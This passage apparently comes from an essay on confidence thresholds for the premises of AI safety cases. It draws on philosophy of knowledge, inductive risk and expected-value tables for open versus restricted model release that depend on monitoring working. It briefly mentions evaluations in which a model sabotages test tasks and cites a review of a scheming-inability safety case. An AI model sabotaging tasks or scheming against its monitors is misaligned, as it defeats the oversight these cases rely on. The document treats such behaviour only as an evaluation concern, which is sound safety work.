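Compared with holding back, open release gains 10 if the premise is true and loses 1,000 if it is false, so it is better only if the developer's credence in the premise is above 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. Compared with restricted release, it gains only 2 if the premise is true and does worse by 950 if it is false, which raises the threshold to 950/952, or about 0.998. Open release is the best of the three options only above the higher threshold. Adding a safer option that keeps most of the benefit therefore reduces the doubt the developer can tolerate from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500. Restricted release is better than holding back at any credence above 50/58, or about 0.862.

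If the developer treats the premise as settled, it will choose open release, which is worth 10 if the premise is true. At a credence of 0.99, open release has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −0.1. The best choice, restricted release, has an expected value of 7.42. Treating the premise as settled therefore lowers the expected value of the developer's choice by 7.52.

The developer could also test the premise before deciding. With a test that was always right and took no time or resources, it would release the model openly if the premise proved true and hold it back otherwise, for an expected value of 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. That is 2.48 better than restricted release without a test. Of that gain, 1.98 comes from releasing openly when the premise is true, and 0.50 from avoiding a restricted release that goes wrong. If the test does take time or resources, the developer should run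 it only if they reduce the expected value by no more than 2.48.

| Credence | Open | Restricted | Holding back | Cost of assuming the premise | Value of a perfect free test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −192 | −3.6 | 0 | 192 | 8 |
| 0.90 | −91 | 2.2 | 0 | 93.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 7.42 | 0 | 7.52 | 2.48 |
| 0.999 | 8.99 | 7.942 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which can greatly reduce their value. Suppose a true premise always passes the test, but a false one also passes half the time. Starting from a credence of 0.99, a pass raises the developer's credence to about 0.995, which is still below 0.998. The developer would choose restricted release anyway, and the test is worth only 0.25. If the test instead caught nine out of ten false premises, a pass would raise the credence to about 0.999. The developer could then release the model openly, and the test would be worth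 1.48. Before running a test, a developer should ask whether any result could change the decision.

### When an assumption is harmless

In this example, a developer with a credence of 0.999 in the premise loses nothing by assuming it, because open release is the best option whether or not the developer takes its doubt into account. More generally, a person can assume a premise without loss when the option that is best if the premise is true is also best after accounting for the chance that it is false.

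The philosopher Dustin Locke defends a closely related condition. He argues that a proposition must be "practically certain" before people may simply assume it in deciding what to do, instead of reasoning carefully about probabilities. This means that any difference between its probability and certainty is irrelevant to the decision. Other philosophers require instead that people know the proposition, or that they are justified in believing that they know it. For the choice between the three releases, a credence of 0.999 makes the monitoring premise practically certain, but a credence of 0.99 does not.

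An assumption can be harmless to a decision even when it is probably false. If a developer should keep a secure record of how people use its model whether or not monitoring works, assuming that monitoring works will not lead it to the wrong decision about the record. But such an assumption may still distort a claim about risk. The developer with a credence of 0.999 is right to choose open release, but if it reports no chance of losing 1,000, it leaves out a chance of 1 in 1,000.

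A developer has to recheck whether an assumption is harmless each time it gets a new option. Suppose its credence is 0.995 and it can only choose between open release and holding back. Open release has an expected value of 4.95, so the assumption does no harm. If someone then works out how to vet customers, restricted release becomes possible, with an expected value of 7.71. The assumption now lowers the expected value by 2.76, although the developer has learned nothing new about monitoring.

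A riskier option can have the same effect. Suppose the credence is 0.999 and the developer could add a feature to the open release that would make it worth 11 if the premise is true and −5,000 if it is false. A developer who treated the premise as settled would add the feature, because 11 is more than the original release's 10. But the expected value of the release is about 5.99 with the feature and 8.99 without it.

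A new, easier way to check a premise can also raise the confidence needed to act without checking. In one of Weatherson's examples, Zeno is walking to a bookshop and has a credence of 0.95 that he remembers where it is. If he can check only by paying a dollar to directory enquiries, he may as well walk on, since a mistake would waste just a few minutes. Then he gets a phone with a map. Looking at it is a slight distraction, but Weatherson estimates that walking to the wrong corner would be at least twenty times as bad. At 20 to 1, Zeno needs a credence of 0.952 to walk on without looking, so he should look. A safety team that had good reason to skip a slow and expensive test should reconsider when someone invents a quick one.

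These checks cover only the options that somebody has thought of. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, lists ten ways a table of options and outcomes can misrepresent a decision. They include leaving out an option, leaving out a possible state of the world, and treating several options as one. If the developer's table combined open and restricted release in a single row, nobody could use it to discover that the safer kind was better.

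### Whether the cost of error changes what people know

Many people would say that Sarah knows which sandwich has almond butter when she serves Almira, but not when she serves Algernon. Ross and Schroeder explain this with the principle that a person doesn't know something if it would be irrational for her to act as if it were true. Sarah can't rationally act as if the sandwich on the right is safe for Algernon, so she doesn't know that it is.

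Philosophers call this kind of view pragmatic encroachment. Ganson describes it in *Great Expectations* as the claim that practical considerations, such as how bad it would be to act on a false belief, can affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. Two people could have the same evidence and equally reliable methods, yet only one of them might know. In a well-known example from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, a stranger tells a traveller in Boston that a train stops at Foxboro. The stranger's word seems enough to justify believing this if the traveller is on the way to a relaxed holiday and doesn't much care where the train stops, but not if the traveller's career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly.

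Ganson rejects the view that believing something is just having a credence above a threshold that rises with how bad an error would be, partly because of a story about a detective on a cruise ship. One of 10,000 suspects is a murderer, and the detective has no evidence against any of them in particular, so his credence that the ship's chef is innocent is 0.9999. He can't conclude that the chef is innocent, because the same reasoning would clear every suspect. He then finds a plumber's bloodstained tools in a place that only plumbers can easily reach. The chef could have got in with great difficulty, so the detective's credence in the chef's innocence falls to 0.9991. But now he can reasonably believe that the chef is innocent, because he has good evidence that the plumber did it. Ganson concludes that belief also involves dispositions to reason, speak and feel in certain ways. The story counts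 against defining belief as high credence, but it doesn't affect the threshold for action, because a person can decide whether to take a risk without first deciding whether to call their attitude a belief.

Supporters of encroachment often say that doubt matters when it affects what a person should do, and that knowing is harder when more is at stake. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, argue that these two ideas fit together badly, and Fantl and McGrath (2019) reply in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*. The Red-Blue game separates the ideas, because a tiny doubt about Agincourt should change Anisa's choice even though she can lose only $50. Weatherson keeps only the idea about doubt. As with belief, a person knows something only if taking it for granted would not change the right answer to any question that interests them.

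The usual objection is that how bad an error would be should affect what people do, not what they know. Sarah learns nothing about the sandwiches when Algernon arrives, so it is odd to say that she stops knowing which is which. She can know it and still refuse to risk her nephew's life on it. Weatherson thinks that most philosophers who write about such cases hold this view. Brown may be one of them. *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (2008) criticises an argument for encroachment based on the idea that knowledge is the standard for reasoning about what to do.

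Weatherson replies that the objection leads people to say strange things. Chamari has read the same history book as Anisa. A supernatural visitor offers her a bet that gives a baby one second of joy if the battle was in 1415 and condemns all of humanity to eternal suffering if it was not. She sensibly refuses. If she still knows the date, she should be able to say, "The battle was in 1415, but it might not have been, so I won't take the bet," which sounds like a contradiction. Someone who thinks in credences can avoid it by having her say that the date is very probably 1415, but that would also better describe what she knew before the visitor arrived.

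Experiments on how people use the word "know" have not settled whether knowing something takes more confidence when more is at stake. In 2010 Feltz and Zarpentine told volunteers about a truck driver who approaches a rickety bridge and hears that 15 other trucks have crossed it safely. When the bridge spanned a thousand-foot drop, 36% of volunteers said the driver did not know that he would get across, compared with 27% when it spanned a three-foot ditch. The difference was not statistically significant. Weatherson adds that the story leaves out what the driver would lose by taking another route, so nobody can work out how much confidence he needed.

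Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, offer a compromise. They imagine two Manchester City fans, Liam and Noel, whose statistical model gives their team a 90% chance of beating Norwich City. Both have a credence of 0.9 in a win, but Liam believes outright that City will win, while Noel, who is more anxious to avoid error, suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither makes a mistake, because the evidence is strong enough to permit belief but too weak to require it. When the evidence permits both attitudes, practical considerations can determine which one a person should adopt. The traveller whose career is at risk ought to suspend judgement about Foxboro, even though the evidence justifies belief as much for that traveller as for the one on holiday.

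This avoids a difficulty for encroachment. If the consequences of missing a meeting can affect whether the evidence justifies a belief, it is hard to explain why a bribe or a threat could not. Quanbeck and Worsnip can say that a bribe gives someone a practical reason to believe something without improving the evidence for it. But their compromise depends on the claim that the same evidence can permit one person both to believe and to suspend judgement. Someone who thinks that evidence always determines which of the two is justified will reject that claim.

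The developer with a credence of 0.99 should choose restricted release on any of these views. A supporter of encroachment would say that the developer does not know the premise for the purpose of an open release. An opponent would say that the developer may well know the premise but should not take the risk, and Quanbeck and Worsnip could say that it ought to suspend judgement. Only one view that Weatherson discusses gives a different answer. On that view, people may always act on what they know, so Anisa's choice was rational, and perhaps accepting Chamari's terrible bet is too. A safety team could not safely follow this advice, because it would have to be sure that it knew the premise.

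A view about knowledge could affect the result in one way. If a developer counts the premise as part of its evidence, it will give the premise a probability of 1, which passes any threshold. In another version of the Red-Blue game, Parveen glimpses an old friend across a restaurant, although she thought he was living in Italy. If she counts his presence as evidence, she will be certain of it and see no reason to avoid betting on it. She should instead ask how likely he is to be there, given the glimpse and what she had heard about his living in Italy. A developer should likewise base its credence that monitoring works on test results and past incidents.

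### Avoiding the full calculation

One objection to using the formula is that it requires the work that assuming the premise was meant to save. To find L and g, a developer has to work out what would happen if the premise were false. That would also mean relying on other premises, and if each of those needed its own threshold, the calculations would never end.

A rough upper limit on the expected loss from assuming a premise is often enough. If the premise is true, assuming it loses nothing, because it leads to the best available option. If it is false, the loss is at most the difference in value between the chosen option and the best alternative. The expected loss is therefore no more than the probability that the premise is false multiplied by the largest possible difference. In the release example, this limit is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, and the actual figure is 7.52. The developer could have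 calculated the limit without knowing anything about the value of restricted release.

Suppose a team is confident that a premise has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false and that an error would cost no more than £1 million. Assuming the premise is true then has an expected cost of at most £1,000, so a full analysis costing £20,000 isn't worthwhile. If an error could cost £1 billion, the limit on the expected cost rises to £1 million and the analysis may well be worthwhile. This method is least helpful for premises about catastrophes, because people often can't give a reliable upper limit for the harm or for the chance that the premise is false.

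The limits depend on premises, as does every other way of making the decision. Ganson quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that anyone who calculates probabilities already has beliefs about which actions are possible and what they could lead to. Kim argues in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (2012) that because nobody can take account of everything, people build a small model of each decision to suit their goals.

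Adding a column for "anything else" would not make a model complete. Weatherson considers someone planning a Super Bowl party whose model has a column for each of the 32 teams that might win. A thirty-third column for "none of these teams" would cover both the cancellation of the game, which would ruin the party, and a win by a brand-new team, which might make it a huge success. The planner can't say what a party would be worth in that column without some idea of how likely each of these is. A safety team would have the same problem with a column for "some other failure", which might mean anything from a brief outage to a disaster.

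People can also use default rules. Ross and Schroeder say that beliefs serve two conflicting aims, reaching good decisions and avoiding too much thinking. For illustration, they adopt a proposal that a set of beliefs is rational to the extent that it follows from rules that best balance the two. The comparison is between whole rules, so nobody has to justify each assumption separately.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 routine decisions a year that rely on suppliers' specifications, and checking each specification would cost £200. Trusting them all saves £200,000 a year. If the resulting errors cost £50,000 a year, the company is £150,000 better off. But a single £10 million error would cancel more than 60 years of those net savings, so the company still needs to check any specification where an error could cost that much.

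One way to build in exceptions is to record, for each premise, a limit on the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. Wheeler adapts a model from the philosopher Henry Kyburg in which a person who fully believes something acts as if it is true whenever the ratio is below that limit. For a premise with a credence of 0.99, the limit should be 99 to 1. The choice between open and restricted release has a ratio of 475 to 1. A reviewer who saw both figures could tell that the developer should not assume the premise for that choice, without repeating the analysis that produced the credence.

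Someone still has to notice when an exception applies. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, observes that people can't consciously consider whether to doubt a belief without already starting to doubt it. They need a kind of vigilance that prompts them to stop relying on a belief when a mistake would be too serious or when checking has become easy enough. Vigilance fails if they are wrong about the stakes. In Weatherson's example, Coraline is offered a bet that pays her a dollar if the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415 and otherwise makes her pay the number of dollars written on a slip of paper. She saw a few minutes ago that the number is one billion, but is somehow convinced that it is ten. Her memory of a good history book is reliable enough for a bet at ten to one, so she accepts and wins. Her confidence about the battle was reasonable, but the bet allowed only about a hundred-millionth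 of the doubt she thought it did.

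## Which decision sets the cost of error, and who judges it

The confidence threshold depends on how the loss from acting on a false premise compares with the gain from acting on a true one. Estimating either requires knowing what the action is and whose gains and losses count. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1940s, when some began to claim that scientists cannot decide whether a hypothesis has enough support without judging how bad a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

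### Rudner's argument

The best-known version of the claim comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, where "qua" means "in the role of". The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
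3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in their role as scientists.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People would want much more confidence in the first, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

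Others had already pointed out that values affect which problems scientists study. Rudner thought this a weak argument, since an opponent could reply that scientists choose a problem before the research begins. The judgement in the third premise is harder to dismiss, because scientists make it when they decide what to conclude from the evidence.

Rudner also wondered how confident the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to be that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He asked what probability they demanded, why they did not demand a higher one, and whether they ever consciously considered the problem in this form. "Very confident" would not have been a sufficient answer. If a runaway reaction would have been a million times as bad as going without the bomb, a doubt of one in 100,000 would have been about ten times too large.

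### Jeffrey's objection

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgements, but concluded that they should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether this is enough evidence to accept that the whole batch is safe depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Jeffrey points out that we can't determine this from the hypothesis alone, because the vaccine could be for children, as one would naturally assume, or for pet monkeys.

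Suppose the evidence justifies a credence of 0.99 that a batch of vaccine is safe. A vet might need 0.95 to vaccinate a monkey, and a doctor 0.9999 to vaccinate a child. The doctor may use a batch that is too risky if the scientist accepts the hypothesis, and the vet may throw away a batch that was good enough if the scientist rejects it. Always applying the strictest standard gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may rely on in countless decisions where errors have different consequences.

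Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who thought that people choose actions rather than "accept hypotheses". Someone may choose the same action they would choose if they knew a hypothesis was true, without accepting the hypothesis. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, a skater who is four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break should try it. The ice will either hold or break, but the skater can decide to go without treating it as certain to hold.

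The objection also applies to rules that don't use probabilities. For cases where nobody can justify a prior probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose greatest risk is smallest. Jeffrey replies that the best procedure still depends on whether one is vaccinating children or monkeys, and that following Wald's rule everywhere would be extremely pessimistic. In the earlier example of three kinds of release, a developer who looked only at the worst outcome of each option would always hold the model back, even with a credence of 0.999 that monitoring works.

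Jeffrey proposes instead that the scientist report one probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh how bad an error would be in their own case. The scientist could also make a separate decision for each use. Jeffrey admits that the first proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be difficult to carry out, and does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

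### Whether stating a probability is also an acceptance

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only state probabilities. Rudner argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has a probability of 0.99 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.99, and must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but regarded Rudner's objection as one of the most serious difficulties for the view.

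The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress, in which each probability needs another to support it. Tobias Henschen, also a philosopher, replied in 2021 that the regress soon ends in practice. Someone testing whether a chemical causes cancer in rats can estimate the probabilities that it has no effect, that the statistical assumptions hold, and that the tissue samples were correctly classified. The scientist needs no further estimate and doesn't have to accept any of these claims outright.

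A person can also include doubt about a probability in the probability itself. Suppose a safety team calculates a credence of 0.99 in a premise but thinks there is a 20% chance its method is faulty, in which case the credence should be 0.90. Its overall credence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.972. The team can report that figure without first deciding whether to accept the method.

Rudner's reply still has some force, because the team has to stop checking at some point, and it has good reason to check for longer if a mistake could kill people than if it would only annoy them. The team needs to find out whether the right credence is 0.97 or 0.99 if the threshold for the decision is 0.98, but not if the threshold is 0.6. The consequences of error should therefore affect how much work the team puts into estimating the credence, but they should not bias the estimate up or down.

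Reporting uncertainty is also difficult in practice. Gregor Betz has proposed that scientists avoid value judgements by hedging, for example by stating a probability or the conditions on which a result depends. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) describes objections based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which asks its authors to use standard confidence scales. Critics say the scales are too coarse. The panel's fourth report also made no prediction about the melting of West Antarctic ice, because its authors had excluded a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. They had to decide what counted as evidence before they could state their confidence.

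A scientist can at least tell people how to use a probability. Henschen takes an example from Gerhard Schurz, in which seismologists are 95% confident that there will be no major earthquake in the next few days. They can advise people to leave home if staying through an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily, instead of announcing that there won't be an earthquake. The residents then decide how bad each outcome would be.

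### Deciding what to believe and how to act

Isaac Levi rejected both Rudner's conclusion and Jeffrey's alternative. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (first published in 1960), he argued that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their own preferences affect the result. His main point, as Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, was that a person can accept a hypothesis without having a practical aim. Acceptance does require some minimum probability, but the rules of scientific inference, rather than the investigator's values, might set it. Levi left open whether those rules would give every investigator the same minimum.

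Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, argued that people can use statistical methods without defining accepting a hypothesis as acting on it. On this approach, a scientist whose test finds no significant effect should suspend judgement instead of accepting that there is no effect. The same caution is useful for inability arguments. If a model fails a set of hacking exercises, a developer may have no reason yet to believe that it can hack, but that is different from having good reason to believe that it can't.

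Audi applies Levi's distinction to Rudner's drug and argues that someone can accept a claim before being ready to trust it. A scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic, and hope that doctors will eventually prescribe it, but still oppose general use until there are more tests. The same scientist might take the drug if the only alternative was death.

Henschen gives the discovery of the Higgs boson as an example of a decision about belief. Physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one less than once in three million times. They had technical reasons for this, such as having looked for a signal in many places. They didn't have to decide how to divide benefits and harms between companies and the public. Henschen thinks scientists studying a toxic chemical could set a standard in a similar way and leave the authorities to decide whether to regulate the chemical.

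A board reading a safety case must decide whether to release a system as well as what to believe about it. Levi's distinction between these two decisions still helps the people who write the case. They can estimate how likely a premise is to be true without considering how much the company wants the release, and the board can then decide whether that probability is high enough.

### Choices the decision-maker never sees

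Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), objects that scientists can't leave it to others to weigh all the consequences of error. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so a mistaken conclusion can do predictable harm. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, and officials who read the conclusion may never hear about those choices. Douglas argues that scientists who ignore the likely consequences give up a moral responsibility that everyone has.

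Henschen's rat example shows how such choices can change a result. Suppose 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin develop tumours, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in this direction about 4% of the time, so the result is significant at the common 5% level but not at 1%. If five of the 25 tumours were borderline and the pathologist had classed them as harmless, the comparison would be 20 against 15, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. Someone reading only the final figure would not know that the result depended on five difficult judgements.

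AI evaluators face similar choices. If a model clearly sabotages 2 of 1,000 test tasks and behaves ambiguously in another 8, its sabotage rate is between 0.2% and 1%. An evaluator who reports only the lower figure has made part of the release decision. Henschen suggests giving both an upper and a lower bound in borderline cases, which would leave that part of the decision to the board.

Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, worried that Rudner's argument makes bias hard to criticise. Ohnesorge describes one of Wilholt's cases, in which industry-funded researchers tested bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that acts like oestrogen, on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen. The researchers could say they were guarding against a false alarm that would deprive people of useful products. Wilholt answers that researchers need shared standards to trust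 one another's results, even if no standard is the only rational one. On his view, breaking a shared standard to make a preferred result more likely is a failure of research as well as of ethics.

Ohnesorge adds that a shared standard can be flawed and favour industry, so researchers should keep testing whether it works. A company could follow every accepted procedure for evaluating AI models and still use tests that tend to miss dangerous behaviour.

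Philosophers still disagree about the broader question of whether social and ethical values belong in scientific reasoning. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* reports that most philosophers of science now reject the ideal of keeping them out. In *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, Brown and Stegenga find that the best modern version of that argument is logically valid after a small repair, but they leave open whether its premises are true. Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who gives up the ideal must also accept some of the bias that comes from funders. In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) think that using social values to set standards of evidence would usually make scientific conclusions less well justified, partly because there is no agreed way to settle disputes about those values.

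People writing a safety case can use ideas from both sides without having to agree about whether pure science is free of values. They should choose their tests and their rules for classifying results before they see the data, and tell the board about any choice that could have changed the conclusion.

### What naming the decision settles

A safety case answers part of Jeffrey's objection because it is written for a specific decision. A developer who writes a case for releasing a model to vetted customers can estimate what would happen if monitoring failed among those customers, just as a doctor can estimate the harm from a bad batch of vaccine once she knows who will receive it.

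A vague description of the decision makes it hard to judge how much harm an error could do. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for "internal deployment" of a model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that this might mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Gmail. An error could do far more harm under the second reading. The review recommends that developers give reviewers a description of the environment in which the system will run and of the system itself, including whether the case covers only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

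### Carrying a premise into another decision

Jeffrey's objection applies again when someone reuses a premise from one safety case in another, as when Barrett and colleagues adapted DeepMind's case for an imaginary robotics company. Suppose a company uses an AI model to write code and has a credence of 0.98 that its reviewers catch every serious security flaw. It first uses the model for internal tools. If the premise is true, the company gains £1 million compared with not using the model, and if it is false, the company loses £9 million. Later, a customer wants to use the same model and reviewers for software that runs a payment network. The possible gain is now £4 million and the possible loss is £796 million.

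| | Internal tools | Payment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the premise is true | £1 million | £4 million |
| Loss if it is false | £9 million | £796 million |
| Confidence threshold | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Credence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Expected value | £0.8 million | −£12 million |

The evidence about the reviewers is the same for both systems, but a credence of 0.98 is enough for the internal tools and too low for the payment network. If the internal tools' safety case includes only the premise that reviewers catch all serious flaws, whoever writes the payment network's may copy the premise without noticing that its credence is too low. Recording the credence beside the premise would let them check it against the new threshold.

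Wider deployment can raise the confidence threshold even if every customer uses the model in the same way. Suppose each customer gains £500 from a service and would lose £10,000 if it failed. The threshold for each customer is 0.952. But if the service fails for 1,000 customers at once, they can't turn to one another for help, and each might lose £100,000, which raises the threshold to 0.995.

A new use can also change the credence. The customer may have less experienced reviewers, or a new version of the model may introduce flaws that are harder to spot. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a system's owner may not control updates to the model inside it, and that changes to prompts, tools or how users work can alter the risk. A company that builds a product on another firm's model could therefore lose the support for a premise without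 changing anything itself.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, uses "assurance renewal" to mean deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies after a system changes. One way to gather evidence is to run the updated system alongside the old one and measure its errors before giving it full control. There is still little direct evidence that anyone can automatically recertify systems that change continuously.

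Developers also need to know when to reassess a premise. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested tracking each assumption in a risk model along with its evidence and a level of confidence. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update, so that updates don't depend on a fixed timetable alone. Examples include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. Another possible trigger, based on the payment network example, is a new decision whose ratio of loss to gain is above the limit that the credence supports, which is 49 to 1 in that example.

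### Whose losses count

The threshold also depends on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose a developer would gain £10 million from a release if a premise is true and lose £40 million if it is false. Its threshold is 40/50, or 0.8. But if the premise is false, people outside the company would lose another £950 million. Counting their losses raises the threshold to 990/1,000, or 0.99. A developer with a credence of 0.95 in the premise would expect to gain £7.5 million from the release, but the expected loss is £40 million when other people's losses are included.

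Outsiders may also benefit. If customers would gain £90 million when the premise is true, the total gain is £100 million and the threshold falls to about 0.908. The release now has a positive expected value at a credence of 0.95.

| Gains counted | Losses counted | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's (£10 million) | Developer's (£40 million) | 0.8 |
| Developer's (£10 million) | Everyone's (£990 million) | 0.99 |
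| Everyone's (£100 million) | Everyone's (£990 million) | 0.908 |
| Everyone's (£100 million) | Developer's (£40 million) | 0.286 |

The last row shows the most dangerous mistake. A company could make it by counting everything its product might do for society but only its own legal and financial risks. Leaving outsiders out of both the gains and the losses lowers the threshold only when the developer's ratio of loss to gain is smaller than the ratio for everyone combined. The developer of a cheap medical tool might have a larger ratio, because a lawsuit could ruin it while patients receive most of the benefit. It might then hold back a tool that would do more good than harm.

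Adding up everyone's gains and losses leaves out who receives them. Suppose a million customers gain £90 each, while the £950 million loss would fall on 950 people who never used the product. The expected benefit may exceed the expected harm, but those 950 people face a 5% chance of losing £1 million each for something they did not choose. A regulator could reasonably add a risk limit, the highest probability of a specified harm it will tolerate. With a limit of 1%, the premise would need a credence of at least 0.99, however much the customers stood to gain.

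### Who should set the cost

Legal liability could make a developer count other people's losses, but only up to the amount it can pay. If the developer could lose at most £200 million before going bankrupt, full liability would raise its threshold from 0.8 to about 0.952, still below 0.99. Money also can't compensate people who have died. Regulators therefore have a stronger case for setting the cost of error when the possible harm is irreversible or large enough to bankrupt the developer.

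At least some developers have done little so far to involve outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checks whether companies consult the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, and whether they explain departures from the standards of other industries. One company scores 0% on both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to tie criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and says affected members of the public should work on it along with developers, standards bodies and researchers.

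A regulator can also misjudge the stakes, since officials may be blamed for allowing a disaster but hardly ever for delaying a benefit. In the example above, a regulator who counted everyone's losses but ignored the customers' gains would demand a credence of 0.99 instead of 0.908. Setting one threshold for every AI system would repeat the mistake of holding vaccines for monkeys to the standard for children's vaccines. The regulator would do better to publish how it values particular harms and benefits, and let the threshold vary with the use.

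Setting the cost of error is also not enough on its own. A developer with a credence of 0.97 that faces a threshold of 0.98 has a reason to raise its credence by 0.01, perhaps by classing a few ambiguous test results as harmless. An outside reviewer should therefore check the credence too, with access to the raw results and the rules for classifying them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them as promising, with third-party auditors helping to hold companies to the same standards.

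The developer usually knows most about how its system works, and outsiders know more about what a failure would do to them. It makes sense for the developer to propose a credence, for a reviewer to challenge it, and for a public body to decide how much weight to give harm to people who have no say in the release. Where no such body exists, the developer can still publish the losses it counted and the people it included, so that outsiders can recalculate the threshold. Rudner thought scientists became more objective by stating their value judgements precisely.

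## How doubts about premises add up and limit the safety claim

A regulator that sets a risk limit also limits how much doubt a safety case can contain. Engineers may show that an accident is very unlikely if a premise is true, but it could be thousands of times more likely if the premise is false. The overall risk has to include both possibilities.

### The doubt that a risk limit allows

Suppose the harm has probability a if the premise is true and a higher probability b if it is false. Let d be the doubt about the premise, which is 1 minus the credence in it. The overall probability of harm is then:

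(1 − d) × a + d × b

To keep this at or below a risk limit t, the doubt must satisfy:

d ≤ (t − a) / (b − a)

The numerator is the risk limit minus the risk when the premise is true. The denominator is how much the risk rises if the premise is false.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an AI system causes a major accident, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 if monitoring works and 1 in 10 if it doesn't. To stay within the limit, the developer must be at least about 99.91% confident that monitoring works. If an accident were certain when monitoring didn't work, the developer would need about 99.991% confidence.

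Reducing the risk when the premise is true hardly helps. Cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to zero would raise the tolerable doubt only from 0.0009 to 0.001. Cutting the risk when monitoring fails from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would raise the tolerable doubt tenfold, to 0.009.

The formula also gives the strongest safety claim that a given doubt allows. If the developer is 99% confident that monitoring works, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. The developer can't honestly claim a lower risk by citing the 1 in 100,000 figure, which applies only if monitoring works.

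### Arguments that fail more often than the accidents they describe

The same reasoning applies to a whole argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

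A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Retractions miss many errors, but some fields may be more reliable than medicine.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds:

- **Calculation:** Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1–2% of the time when they give a drug, even though a mistake could kill someone.
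- **Model:** A 1954 American nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.

Their main example is the risk from particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

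That analysis has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The chance of a disaster that the argument missed because of an error would be lower, because the collider could be safe even if the argument was wrong. But to keep that risk below the published figure, the chance of disaster if the argument contained an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

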